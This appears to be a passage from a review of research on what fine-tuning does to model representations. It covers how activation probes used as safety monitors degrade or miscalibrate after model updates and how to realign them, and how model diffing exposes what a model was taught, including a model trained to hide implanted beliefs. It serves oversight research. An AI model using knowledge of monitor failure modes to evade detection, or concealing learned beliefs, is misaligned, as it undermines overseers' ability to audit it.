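The system prompt used in training also affects how widely a learned behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught two models four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, each under 15 different system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt shifted the model's activations from their values with no system prompt. The larger the shift, the more the behaviour stayed confined to the prompt used in training, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models. Hao and Ho's training dialogues had no system prompt, so these results suggest that what was learned from them should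 tend to spread widely.

These methods predict how far a known behaviour will spread, but not which other behaviours will appear with it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may be misaligned in entirely different ways, and it measures eight behaviours separately.

Predicting which behaviours will change requires a theory of what the training data mean. Wu and colleagues used Beck's theory to predict that models trained on "incapable" would answer "I don't know" more often, and that models trained on "worthless" would be less likely to state a need of their own. Both predictions held in all five sets of models. The theory did less well for "unlovable", because models trained on that belief expected only slightly worse treatment from others, and models trained on the other negative beliefs did so almost as much.

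## What happens to old concepts: outputs change before representations

When new training changes a model's answers about an old concept, the model may have lost the concept (erasure) or only stopped using it in its answers (suppression).

Researchers have long studied this difference in image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one category from a list. Suppose a classifier can name ten animals, including the otter. A researcher then trains it on ten more, including the plimmet, without the old pictures. "Otter" is never the right answer in the new training, so every step lowers its score, and the classifier may soon call an otter a plimmet. But the layers below the last one may still respond to otters much as they did before.

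### Probing a classifier that has forgotten

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into ten groups of ten categories. They trained a network on one group after another and did nothing to prevent forgetting. Its accuracy on the first group fell from 82.2 to 20.8 per cent (guessing would score 10). They then trained a new linear probe on the network's activations for the first group's pictures, and it got 64.8 per cent right.

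A network's answers can become useless even if the network hasn't lost any information. For example, if training only shuffled the order of the activations that enter the last layer, that layer's weights would no longer match them, but a new last layer would work as well as the old one did.

Davari and colleagues gave each group its own output layer. In class-incremental learning, a harder version of the task, old and new categories compete in a single list. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026) reports a small experiment with the same photographs. After the later training, accuracy on the first ten categories fell from 54.8 per cent to zero, but a probe on the last block of layers still got 46.8 per cent right, down from 61.6. In the first two blocks, the probe did slightly better than before.

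They conclude that the network mostly kept its knowledge but could no longer access it. The improvement in the early layers suggests another explanation. Those layers detect edges and textures, which help distinguish almost any objects. Because the probe learns the old categories afresh from labelled pictures, it might succeed using these general features even if nothing specific to those categories survived. A useful comparison would be a network trained only on the nine later groups.

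*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) gives some support to this explanation. Soon after training moved on, the average activations for old categories had almost no component in the directions that separate the network's current categories, just like the averages for categories it had not yet learned. Some information about the old categories remained in other directions.

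Mixing old pictures into the new training helps preserve old concepts. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a small store of old pictures was enough to keep a probe of the network's representations accurate, but keeping the network's own answers accurate took a far larger store. A few stored otter pictures form a tight cluster in the activations, so many different boundaries in the last layer can separate them from the plimmets, and most of these boundaries put some other otters on the wrong side.

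### Adding categories in 2026

Researchers now usually start with a network pretrained on many images. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the representations in such networks hardly deteriorate. Many methods also replace the last layer with a nearest-class-mean classifier, which stores the average activations for each category and assigns a new image to the category with the most similar average. Learning the plimmet adds one average and doesn't change the otter's.

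*Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers on the same activations. The table shows accuracy on all categories after the last round of training.

| Test | Ordinary last layer | One average per category | Several averages that follow the drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, 10 rounds | 87.0% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| 200 bird species, 20 rounds | 70.0% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
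| Art and other renditions of objects, 40 rounds | 60.3% | 68.7% | 71.9% |

For the birds, changing only the classifier recovered 14 percentage points, so a large part of the apparent forgetting was in the last layer. The activations for old categories still changed, by more than a shared shift or rotation. The method in the last column therefore keeps some old pictures and uses them to update its averages.

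The network had already trained on ImageNet's thousand categories, which include all those in the third test, so in many cases it was learning to label things it could already recognize.

### A grammar with half its rules removed

To find out when a representation itself disappears, researchers need to know exactly what the model learned. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial grammar in which symbols expand into pairs of lower-level symbols, and eventually into words.

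In a miniature version, the symbol A at the top of the tree can expand into B C or C B. B can become "ka lo" or "mi ta", and C can become "ta ta" or "lo mi". One tree has B and C below A, "ka lo" below B and "ta ta" below C, which gives the sentence "ka lo ta ta". "Ka lo" and "mi ta" are synonyms because both stand for B. No pair stands for both B and C, so each sentence has only one tree.

Each of the three symbols in a tree has two expansions, so the grammar allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences. Keeping only the first rule for each symbol leaves one sentence, "ka lo ta ta".

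In the main experiment, each tree had four levels of rules and 16 words. Each level had 24 symbols, and each symbol had six possible expansions, which allows about 11 trillion sentences. Luo and colleagues trained a small language model on this grammar, then fine-tuned it on sentences that used only three of each symbol's six expansions, which leaves about 344 million possible sentences.

They measured forgetting in three ways:

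- **Use in output.** They had the model write sentences, worked out the trees, and counted how often it used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, it did so half the time.
- **Similarity of representations.** They replaced a kept expansion with a deleted synonym, as in changing "ka lo ta ta" to "mi ta ta ta", and compared the activations from which the model predicts the last word. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats "mi ta" and "ka lo" as the same thing.
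- **Prediction from context.** They measured the model's loss on the last word when deleted rules appeared only earlier in the sentence. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right word. It stays low if the model can still interpret "mi ta" and continue with a kept rule.

The third measurement provides evidence that a probe can't, because the model itself has to use the old synonym to make a good prediction.

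### A fast change and a slow one

The model soon almost stopped using the deleted rules in its output. It dropped the rules nearest the words first and those at the top of the tree last. With three rules kept, each level took about √3 (1.7) times as long to drop as the level below it.

The representations lasted orders of magnitude longer than the outputs. During that time, replacing a kept expansion with a deleted synonym hardly changed the activations, and the model's predictions from contexts containing deleted synonyms stayed close to the best possible. When the activations for the two versions became less similar, these predictions got worse too. The representations at different levels began to fade at about the same time, unlike the outputs.

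Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how the weights move. Their training algorithm, Adam, makes each update roughly as large as the learning rate, η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the updates to a weight keep pointing the same way, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point up and down at random, most of them cancel, and it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

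d/η for a steady push, and (d/η)² for accumulated noise.

Fine-tuning pushes steadily against writing the deleted rules. But once the model has stopped writing them, the training sentences give it no consistent reason to keep or destroy their representations, so these change only through the noise that comes from training on random batches. Halving the learning rate makes the first process take twice as long and the second four times as long. With made-up starting values, this gives:

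| Learning rate | Steps until outputs change | Steps until representations fade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0002 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00005 | 2,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

A lower learning rate therefore also widens the gap between the two. Measurements at three learning rates, spanning a factor of ten, fitted this pattern. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) notes that practitioners usually train pretrained image classifiers at a very low rate, which may help explain why these models keep their representations so well.

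In another test, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it excluded any wrong word whose logit was already more than 8 below the highest, meaning it had less than about a three-thousandth of the top word's probability. The model then stopped suppressing the deleted rules further, but their representations faded on the same schedule, so continued suppression did not cause the fading.

### Speeding up the loss or preventing it

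Weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. This moves the weights away from their old values in about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps when η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. If the noise would take longer than this to destroy the old representations, weight decay destroys them first. Halving the learning rate then only doubles the time they last.

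Luo and colleagues also tried pulling each weight back towards its original value, θ₀:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

A weak pull delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong one preserved them throughout the run. Neither weight decay nor this pull changed how quickly the model stopped writing the deleted rules.

### From an invented grammar to French

Luo and colleagues then trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, and fine-tuned it on English alone. It largely stopped writing French long before the 100th step of fine-tuning.

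To see whether the model could still represent French, the researchers compared its activations for a French sentence with those for the same sentence with its words shuffled. If the two sets of activations become alike, the model is losing the distinction between a meaningful sentence and a jumble. They became much more alike only after about 100 steps. The model also kept its ability to predict English sentences from a French context for longer than its ability to write French. The results were similar for English and Turkish, which share much less structure than English and French do.

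The delay is much shorter here than in the grammar, the only case where Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, so it is unclear whether accumulated noise also explains the loss of French. They also fine-tuned two larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python code in a single formatting style, and found a similar delay only in some cases.

### Removing rules is not the same as teaching new ones

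The main experiment only removes rules, whereas a model that learns about plimmets has to add new facts. Those facts may need the same weights as old ones, and training can then steadily erode an old representation instead of leaving it to drift. Training McClelland's network on the penguin caused this kind of damage.

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer to that case. They replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar, so that "ka lo", for example, might now stand for C. The model quickly lost the ability to make predictions that depended on that level or any above it, then slowly relearned those levels from the bottom up. It took longer to recover when the new rules were at a lower level, because it had to relearn more of the tree.

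The measurements used the new grammar, so they record how well the model had adapted to it, not whether the new rules erased the old representations. Luo and colleagues say that the results do not establish a complete loss, and they leave a thorough analysis to later work.

### What a failed answer can and cannot show

A model that no longer names otters or writes French may still have the concept. Likewise, the forgetting scores in FICO don't show whether the model lost the concepts, although changes in the concepts' circuits suggest that more than its final scores changed.

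The opposite mistake is to assume that a model uses any information a probe can read from it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. One task was to judge whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were true. In every base model, a probe perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones.

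The answers were often much worse. Laubrock scored them by how strongly the model preferred "True" to "False". In the base models, a true statement scored higher than a false one 71 per cent of the time for OLMo 2 and 27 per cent for Apertus. Guessing would give 50 per cent. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the figures were 99 and 100 per cent. A probe trained on plain statements put the negated ones in the wrong order, so the base models may have ignored the word "not".

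But fine-tuning also changed the representation of the statement, at least in OLMo 2. When Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 12, the activations for the statement's words alone produced 82 per cent of the improvement. The probe could not have shown an improvement, because it used activations from the end of the prompt and its score was already perfect.

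Laubrock also taught the OLMo 2 base model to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, using about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. The model became almost perfect at judging similar news texts. On short chat messages, its score on the same measure fell from 48 to 34 per cent, because features that mark AI writing in news often mark human writing in chats. A new probe could still tell human from AI messages 82 per cent of the time, compared with 84 before the training. So the model had learned to rely on the wrong features, even though its activations still contained information that would have improved its answers.

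A tester can check whether a model has lost a concept by giving it text that uses the concept and seeing whether it predicts what follows. This is more informative than prompting the model to produce the concept. When Luo and colleagues gave their model half a sentence that contained deleted rules, it continued almost entirely with kept rules, but these fitted the first half. A new probe can also help, but an old one may fail after an update even if the information survives, as the next section explains.

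Another test is to retrain the model briefly and compare it with one that never learned the concept. After 100 steps of English-only training, the bilingual model recovered its French almost immediately once retrained on French. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had only learned English. But slow relearning doesn't prove that the concept was erased either. In the grammar, relearning began to take longer because the model first had to undo the suppression, even while a probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly.

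## Detectors built before an update and used after it

A company that wants to know when a user's prompt contains personal data, such as a home address, can train a linear probe on the model's activations and have a person check any prompt the probe flags. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected attempts to get round a model's safety training about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size.

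The company then fine-tunes the model, perhaps to teach it about new products, and keeps using the old probe. But training slowly shifts a model's representations even when it doesn't destroy them, and the probe's weights still fit the old representations.

### Ranking and thresholds

A probe scores each prompt, and the company flags every prompt whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Researchers often judge probes by the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a random prompt with personal data scores higher than a random prompt without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three prompts with personal data score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a prompt with personal data and a prompt without it. Only the pair scoring 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order,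 so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

Two other measures do depend on the threshold. Recall is the share of prompts with personal data that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of prompts without personal data that it flags. "Recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate" means the recall when the threshold is set so that the detector flags 1 per cent of the prompts without personal data.

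A detector can keep its AUC and still stop working. Suppose that prompts with personal data score 0.8 on average, other prompts score 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. An update then lowers every score by 0.35, so the averages become 0.45 and −0.15. Every prompt keeps its place in the ranking and the AUC stays the same, but most prompts with personal data now fall below the threshold. How many the detector still catches depends on how widely the scores vary within each group:

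| Standard deviation in each group | Recall before | Recall after | Recall after, threshold lowered to 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 99.9% | 31% | 99.9% |

If the scores are tightly clustered, the detector catches almost nothing, but lowering the threshold by 0.35 fully restores its performance. A new threshold would help much less if the update had moved the two averages closer together, for example to 0.45 and 0.35. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the AUC would then be only 0.76, and any threshold would miss many prompts or raise many false alarms.

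In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) produced both kinds of failure in artificial scores. A uniform shift cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5 to 55 per cent but did not change the AUC. Resetting the threshold recovered 91 per cent of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17 to 37 per cent of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened.

### Which updates break a detector

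Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe as detectors on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Three kinds were trained to detect harmful requests, personal data and high-stakes situations, respectively. The fourth, the refusal detector, was trained to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Duan repeated each test at six layers and with five random samples of training data, for a total of 2,520 tests.

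Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, one on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests, and one on rewriting text to remove personal data. Three more merged the same LoRA corrections into the main weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA correction on top of a quantized model. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and called a probe unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

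| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization, five kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

This difference makes sense, because quantization is designed to preserve the model's outputs, while fine-tuning is meant to change them. However, the evidence on fine-tuning is thinner than it appears from the count of 1,680 cells. Merging a LoRA correction should hardly affect what the model computes, and almost exactly the same cells failed with and without merging. The main results on fine-tuning therefore rest on four training runs for each model.

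### Which detectors break

The type of detector mattered almost as much as the type of update:

| Detector | AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 5% false positives | Large drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data | 0.85 | −0.089 | −14 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | −9 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | −7 points | 21% |
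| Refusal | 0.99 | −0.005 | −2 points | 8% |

These figures mix fine-tuning with quantization, which makes the privacy detector look more robust to fine-tuning than it is. It had 360 large drops, and quantization caused only 16 across all four detectors. So fine-tuning caused a large drop in at least 344 of the privacy detector's 420 fine-tuning cells, or 82 per cent.

Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow, superficial property of a text, and a model may represent it along directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. Some of the fine-tuning also changed how the models handled personal data. But fine-tuning on refusals did little harm to the refusal detector, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the detector most closely related to it.

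A detector can also get seriously worse while its AUC changes only slightly. For high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate fell by 12 points. This can happen because AUC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates far too high to use.

Duan then tried to predict the damage before testing the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the detector, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and measurements of the original activations, such as the distance between the two groups' averages. A fair baseline is a lookup table that predicts the average damage in similar cases. For a family of updates absent from the predictor's training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table. For a model absent from the training, it was 0.67, barely better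 than the table's 0.64. A company could use such predictions to decide which detectors to test first, but it would still have to test them.

### Moved or erased

In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the activations after fine-tuning, and these probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. Most of the information must therefore have survived the update.

Suppose personal data shifts a prompt's activations by 0.6 along one direction, and the old probe measures only that direction. If fine-tuning turns the direction of the shift by 60 degrees, the old probe measures a shift of only 0.6 × cos 60° = 0.3 and can miss the personal data. A new probe can measure along the new direction and detect the full 0.6.

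Training a new probe takes labelled examples, which a company may not have kept. Realignment avoids the need for them. The company runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that turns the new activations back into the old ones. One way is to choose the A that minimizes

Σ ‖A h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

where h_old(x) and h_new(x) are the two models' activations for prompt x. It then applies the old probe to A h_new. The old activations serve as the right answers, so nobody has to say which prompts contain personal data, but the company does need the old model or a record of its activations.

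Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but realignment usually recovered much more. The privacy detector's AUC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment returned it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs, so that the map matched each prompt with a different one, the repair failed badly.

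Applying the map A and then the old probe w is the same as applying a linear probe to the new activations h, because w · (A h) = (Aᵀw) · h. So realignment can only work where a new linear probe could also have worked, but it doesn't need labels to find that probe.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes decayed much faster in models that were still in training, with accuracy falling to near chance within 1,500 steps. A map fitted without labels restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the drift, so the representation had also changed shape. Dingeto also erased information by training a model to make its activations resemble reconstructions of themselves. New probes then lost accuracy too, and realignment could not have fixed that loss.

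### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

Duan's main measure is AUC, so the results don't show what happens when a company also keeps its old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this for detectors of harmful requests. They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public release and counted the false alarms again. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates, all to models with at most 9 billion parameters.

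In one group of nine tests, mostly of updates from a base model to its chat version, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In the other nine, mostly of later updates to chat models, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The type of update may not explain this difference, because Shire and Kim also gave the chat models in the first group raw text without the usual chat formatting.

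In the worst case, a detector's false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent when it was used on the chat version of Mistral-7B, while its AUC fell by less than 0.006. No other test showed a larger change in AUC, and no detector met Duan's criteria for a stale probe. Missed detections are more dangerous than false alarms. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, recall fell from 74 to 37 per cent, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

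If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises all the scores by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 9 per cent. If the spread also grows by a fifth, it flags 13 per cent. If the scores instead fall by one standard deviation, with no change in spread, it flags only 0.04 per cent. Shire and Kim predicted that changes in the average and the spread would account for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. This held in 57 of 63 later tests across several layers. The change in the average alone was enough in 46 tests.

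The company can repair the detector with little work by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and picking the threshold that flags 1 per cent of them. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to within 2 per cent of its target in all nine tests of the first group. The repair does not guarantee that recall will return to its old level. In the worst Mistral case, recall was 40 per cent before the update and 35 per cent after the repair.

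Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. It kept the AUC high, but the false-positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with one way of fitting the map and in 13 of 27 with another. A company that realigns its activations should still check the threshold.

The content of the training mattered more than its length. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either general instructions or safety data for the same number of steps. After only 25 steps, the false-positive rate was typically off by a factor of about 10 with one of the safety datasets, but by about 1.6 with the general one. Training for longer did not increase this error.

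### Comparing each prompt with reference examples

Another approach is to design the detector so that it depends less on the model's exact activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by how similar its activations are to those of fixed reference examples, called anchors. For activations u and an anchor's activations v, they use the angle between them:

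angle = arccos [u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)]

For example, the otter (1, 0, 0) and the plimmet (0.8, 0.6, 0) are 37 degrees apart. With 300 anchors, a prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, and the probe learns from that list. If an update rotated every activation, including the anchors' activations, in the same way, the angles would stay the same.

They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, then tested this on XSTest, the set of safe and unsafe requests that Duan used for the refusal detector. The "global" version joins the activations from six layers before computing the angles, and the "local" version uses one layer at a time. The table gives the range of average changes in AUC across four fine-tunes of each model.

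| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.048 to −0.081 |
| Anchors, global | −0.033 to −0.042 | −0.001 to −0.012 |
| Anchors, local | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.065 to −0.130 |

The global version nearly removed the problem in the larger model and more than halved it in the smaller one. The local version helped the smaller model but made the larger one worse in all four cases. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from combining layers rather than from the angles. A standard probe trained on all six layers at once would be a useful comparison.

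The rotation argument doesn't explain the benefit either. These results used the anchors' activations from the old model. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed those activations with the new model, as the argument requires, the global version did no better overall and sometimes did worse.

Anchors also allow a detector to be moved to an unrelated model, because the list of angles has the same length for any model. On average, detectors moved this way kept at least 85 per cent of the margin by which their AUC exceeded chance. But a detector of correct solutions to maths problems did little better than guessing on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached an AUC of 0.79.

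### Where the studies agree

Duan found that quantization harms detectors much less than fine-tuning does, and Bakker and Louizos found the same. In their tests, quantization changed the average AUC by less than 0.005 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-3B, standard probes lost 0.02 to 0.04, mostly in one layer, so smaller models may be more sensitive to quantization. This comparison is the clearest evidence on size, because Duan's two models come from different companies and so differ in other ways too.

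They disagree on how much harm fine-tuning does, and other studies found very little. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes from four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to their chat versions and to reasoning models trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. This is far heavier training than a small LoRA fine-tune. It turned the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. (A little of the turn could be estimation error. Varshney estimated a similar direction twice in one unchanged model, from different prompts, and the two estimates were 6 to 12 degrees apart.)

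The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, picked the layer where the probe worked best on the original model, whereas the other two studies used six fixed layers regardless of how well the probe worked there. In Shire and Kim's tests, the AUC fell by up to 0.106 at other layers. The test set may also matter, since Tsatsos used XSTest, where Duan's detector held up best. But Bakker and Louizos found large losses on XSTest too, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain why their losses from LoRA were so much smaller.

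All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and the updates were ordinary fine-tunes, compressed versions and public releases. None was designed to introduce a concept, so the results don't show how teaching a model about plimmets would affect a detector. Realignment might also be the wrong repair after an update that does teach a concept. Suppose a company teaches its model that a new kind of ID number is personal data. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones would make the privacy detector respond as it did before the update, when the model treated the number as only a string of digits.

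## Finding out what a model was taught by comparing it with its earlier version

A detector for personal data only helps someone who already knows to look for personal data. An auditor may have to work out what a model learned from just its earlier and later versions, without the training data. Suppose a company downloads a fine-tuned copy of Llama from a public website. The copy chats normally, but it may have learned, incorrectly, that cakes bake at 450°F. The company could ask it hundreds of questions and miss this because none of them were about baking.

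Model diffing means comparing the two versions directly to find out what training changed. Some methods need only the scores each version gives to possible next words, while others need the activations or the weights.

Researchers test these methods on models whose training they know. One standard set includes models that learned false facts from synthetic documents, and models trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. It also includes models that play a guessing game in which they must never say a secret word, and a model that developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

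### Counting the words that gained

The method that needs the least access comes from Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*. Both versions read the same ordinary web text. At each position, the auditor computes for every token v

Δ(v) = (logit of v in the later version) − (logit of v in the earlier version)

and keeps the K tokens that gained the most. The auditor then counts how often each token made the list.

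Here is a made-up example with a vocabulary of five words, three positions and K = 2. The numbers are the gains in logits.

| Text so far | the | river | said | cake | oven | Two largest gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The council" | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | said, cake |
| "Heavy rain fell on" | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | cake, oven |
| "She walked into the" | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | oven, cake |

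"Cake" appears on the list three times, "oven" twice and "said" once. "Said" gained the most after "The council", but only there, so it ranks below the two baking words by count.

This works even if the model never writes "cake". Suppose that after "The council" the logit for "cake" rose from −4 to −3.4, while the logit for "said" is 5.9. "Cake" is then less than one ten-thousandth as likely as "said", so an auditor reading the model's answers would probably never see it. The small rise is a faint version of the priming in the Outlandish experiments, and the count adds it up over many positions. Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, with K = 100.

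A single list can jumble several subjects together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues arrange the largest gains in a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and look for two smaller tables without negative numbers such that

M ≈ W H.

Each row of H is a topic, meaning a group of tokens that tend to gain at the same positions, and W gives the strength of each topic at each position. In a test on a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, one topic contained "Cake", "culinary" and Chinese words for baking and cooking. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", with one stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the synthetic documents. So the method also picks up the style of the training data, and an auditor has to work out which topics matter.

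The hardest test of Diff Mining used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. They had then trained the model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of them. "AI" was among the words that gained most at about 60 per cent of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 15 per cent and "chocolate" at 12.5 per cent.

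That is a good result for one pass over text unrelated to reward models, but Kocher and colleagues already had a list of beliefs to match the words against. An auditor without the list would learn little from matches such as "math", "Tech" and "population". Even "chocolate" would only suggest a topic to ask about.

The results also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced many colour words, which fits a belief that Spanish answers score higher if they name a colour. School maths problems produced "odds", which fits a belief about how to write probabilities.

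### The average change in the activations

An auditor who can run both versions on their own computers can also compare activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. They gave both versions 10,000 samples of web text and looked at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each. For each position j they computed

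δ_j = average over texts of [h_later,j − h_earlier,j]

where h_later,j and h_earlier,j are the two versions' activations at that position. If the difference is (0.9, 0.2) in one text and (1.1, −0.2) in another, the average is (1, 0). The part that depends on the text cancels and the part common to all texts remains.

They read this average in two ways. The first is to translate it into words. For example, they insert it into a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, so the model tends to name what the inserted vector represents. At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top twenty words were relevant to the training, depending on the model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments".

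The second way is to steer the later version by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it answers unrelated requests. The multiple used is the largest that still gives coherent text. When the cat-loving model was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues measured how much this helps by giving the words and the steered answers to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asking it to describe the training. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. For false facts, a grade of 2 meant the agent had found the general subject, and higher grades required specific claims. Other agents could only question the two versions. The table covers 33 test models.

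| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap between the last two columns shows that in most cases the agent discovered the subject without getting most of the details. This matters for an audit because an auditor who knows only that a model has read a lot about baking can't tell whether it learned 350°F or 450°F, and the company would only worry about 450°F.

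Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace comes from a tendency to predict the trained subject everywhere, which Slocum and colleagues had added web pages to prevent. To test this, they took the part of the later version's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the earlier version's. This made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models they tried. In two of them, it improved predictions of ordinary web text, so in those models the trace was a form of overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it made predictions of web text slightly worse, but replacing activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

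### A shared dictionary for two models

An average can blur several changes into one. A crosscoder tries to list them separately. It is a sparse autoencoder, like the one that Slocum and colleagues used to examine implanted beliefs, but it rewrites two models' activations at once. Each feature i has a single strength z_i for a given piece of text, and two vectors, one for each model:

h_earlier ≈ Σ z_i d_i,earlier and h_later ≈ Σ z_i d_i,later

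The lengths of the two vectors indicate which model the feature belongs to:

R_i = ‖d_i,later‖ / (‖d_i,earlier‖ + ‖d_i,later‖)

If both vectors have length 2, R is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If the lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, R is 0.9, and training probably added or strengthened the feature.

Crosscoders often miss what narrow training changes. A crosscoder learns by reducing the squared error of both approximations, and it can use only a few features at a time. Suppose a feature of length 3 occurs in one text in ten in both models. Leaving it out adds an average of 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 to the squared error for each model, or 1.8 in all. Leaving out a new feature of length 1 that occurs only in the later model, in one text in a hundred, adds 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. Including the old feature therefore reduces the error 180 times as much as including the new one, even if the auditor only wants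 to know about the new one.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a second error for the difference between the models:

‖(h_later − h_earlier) − Σ z_i (d_i,later − d_i,earlier)‖²

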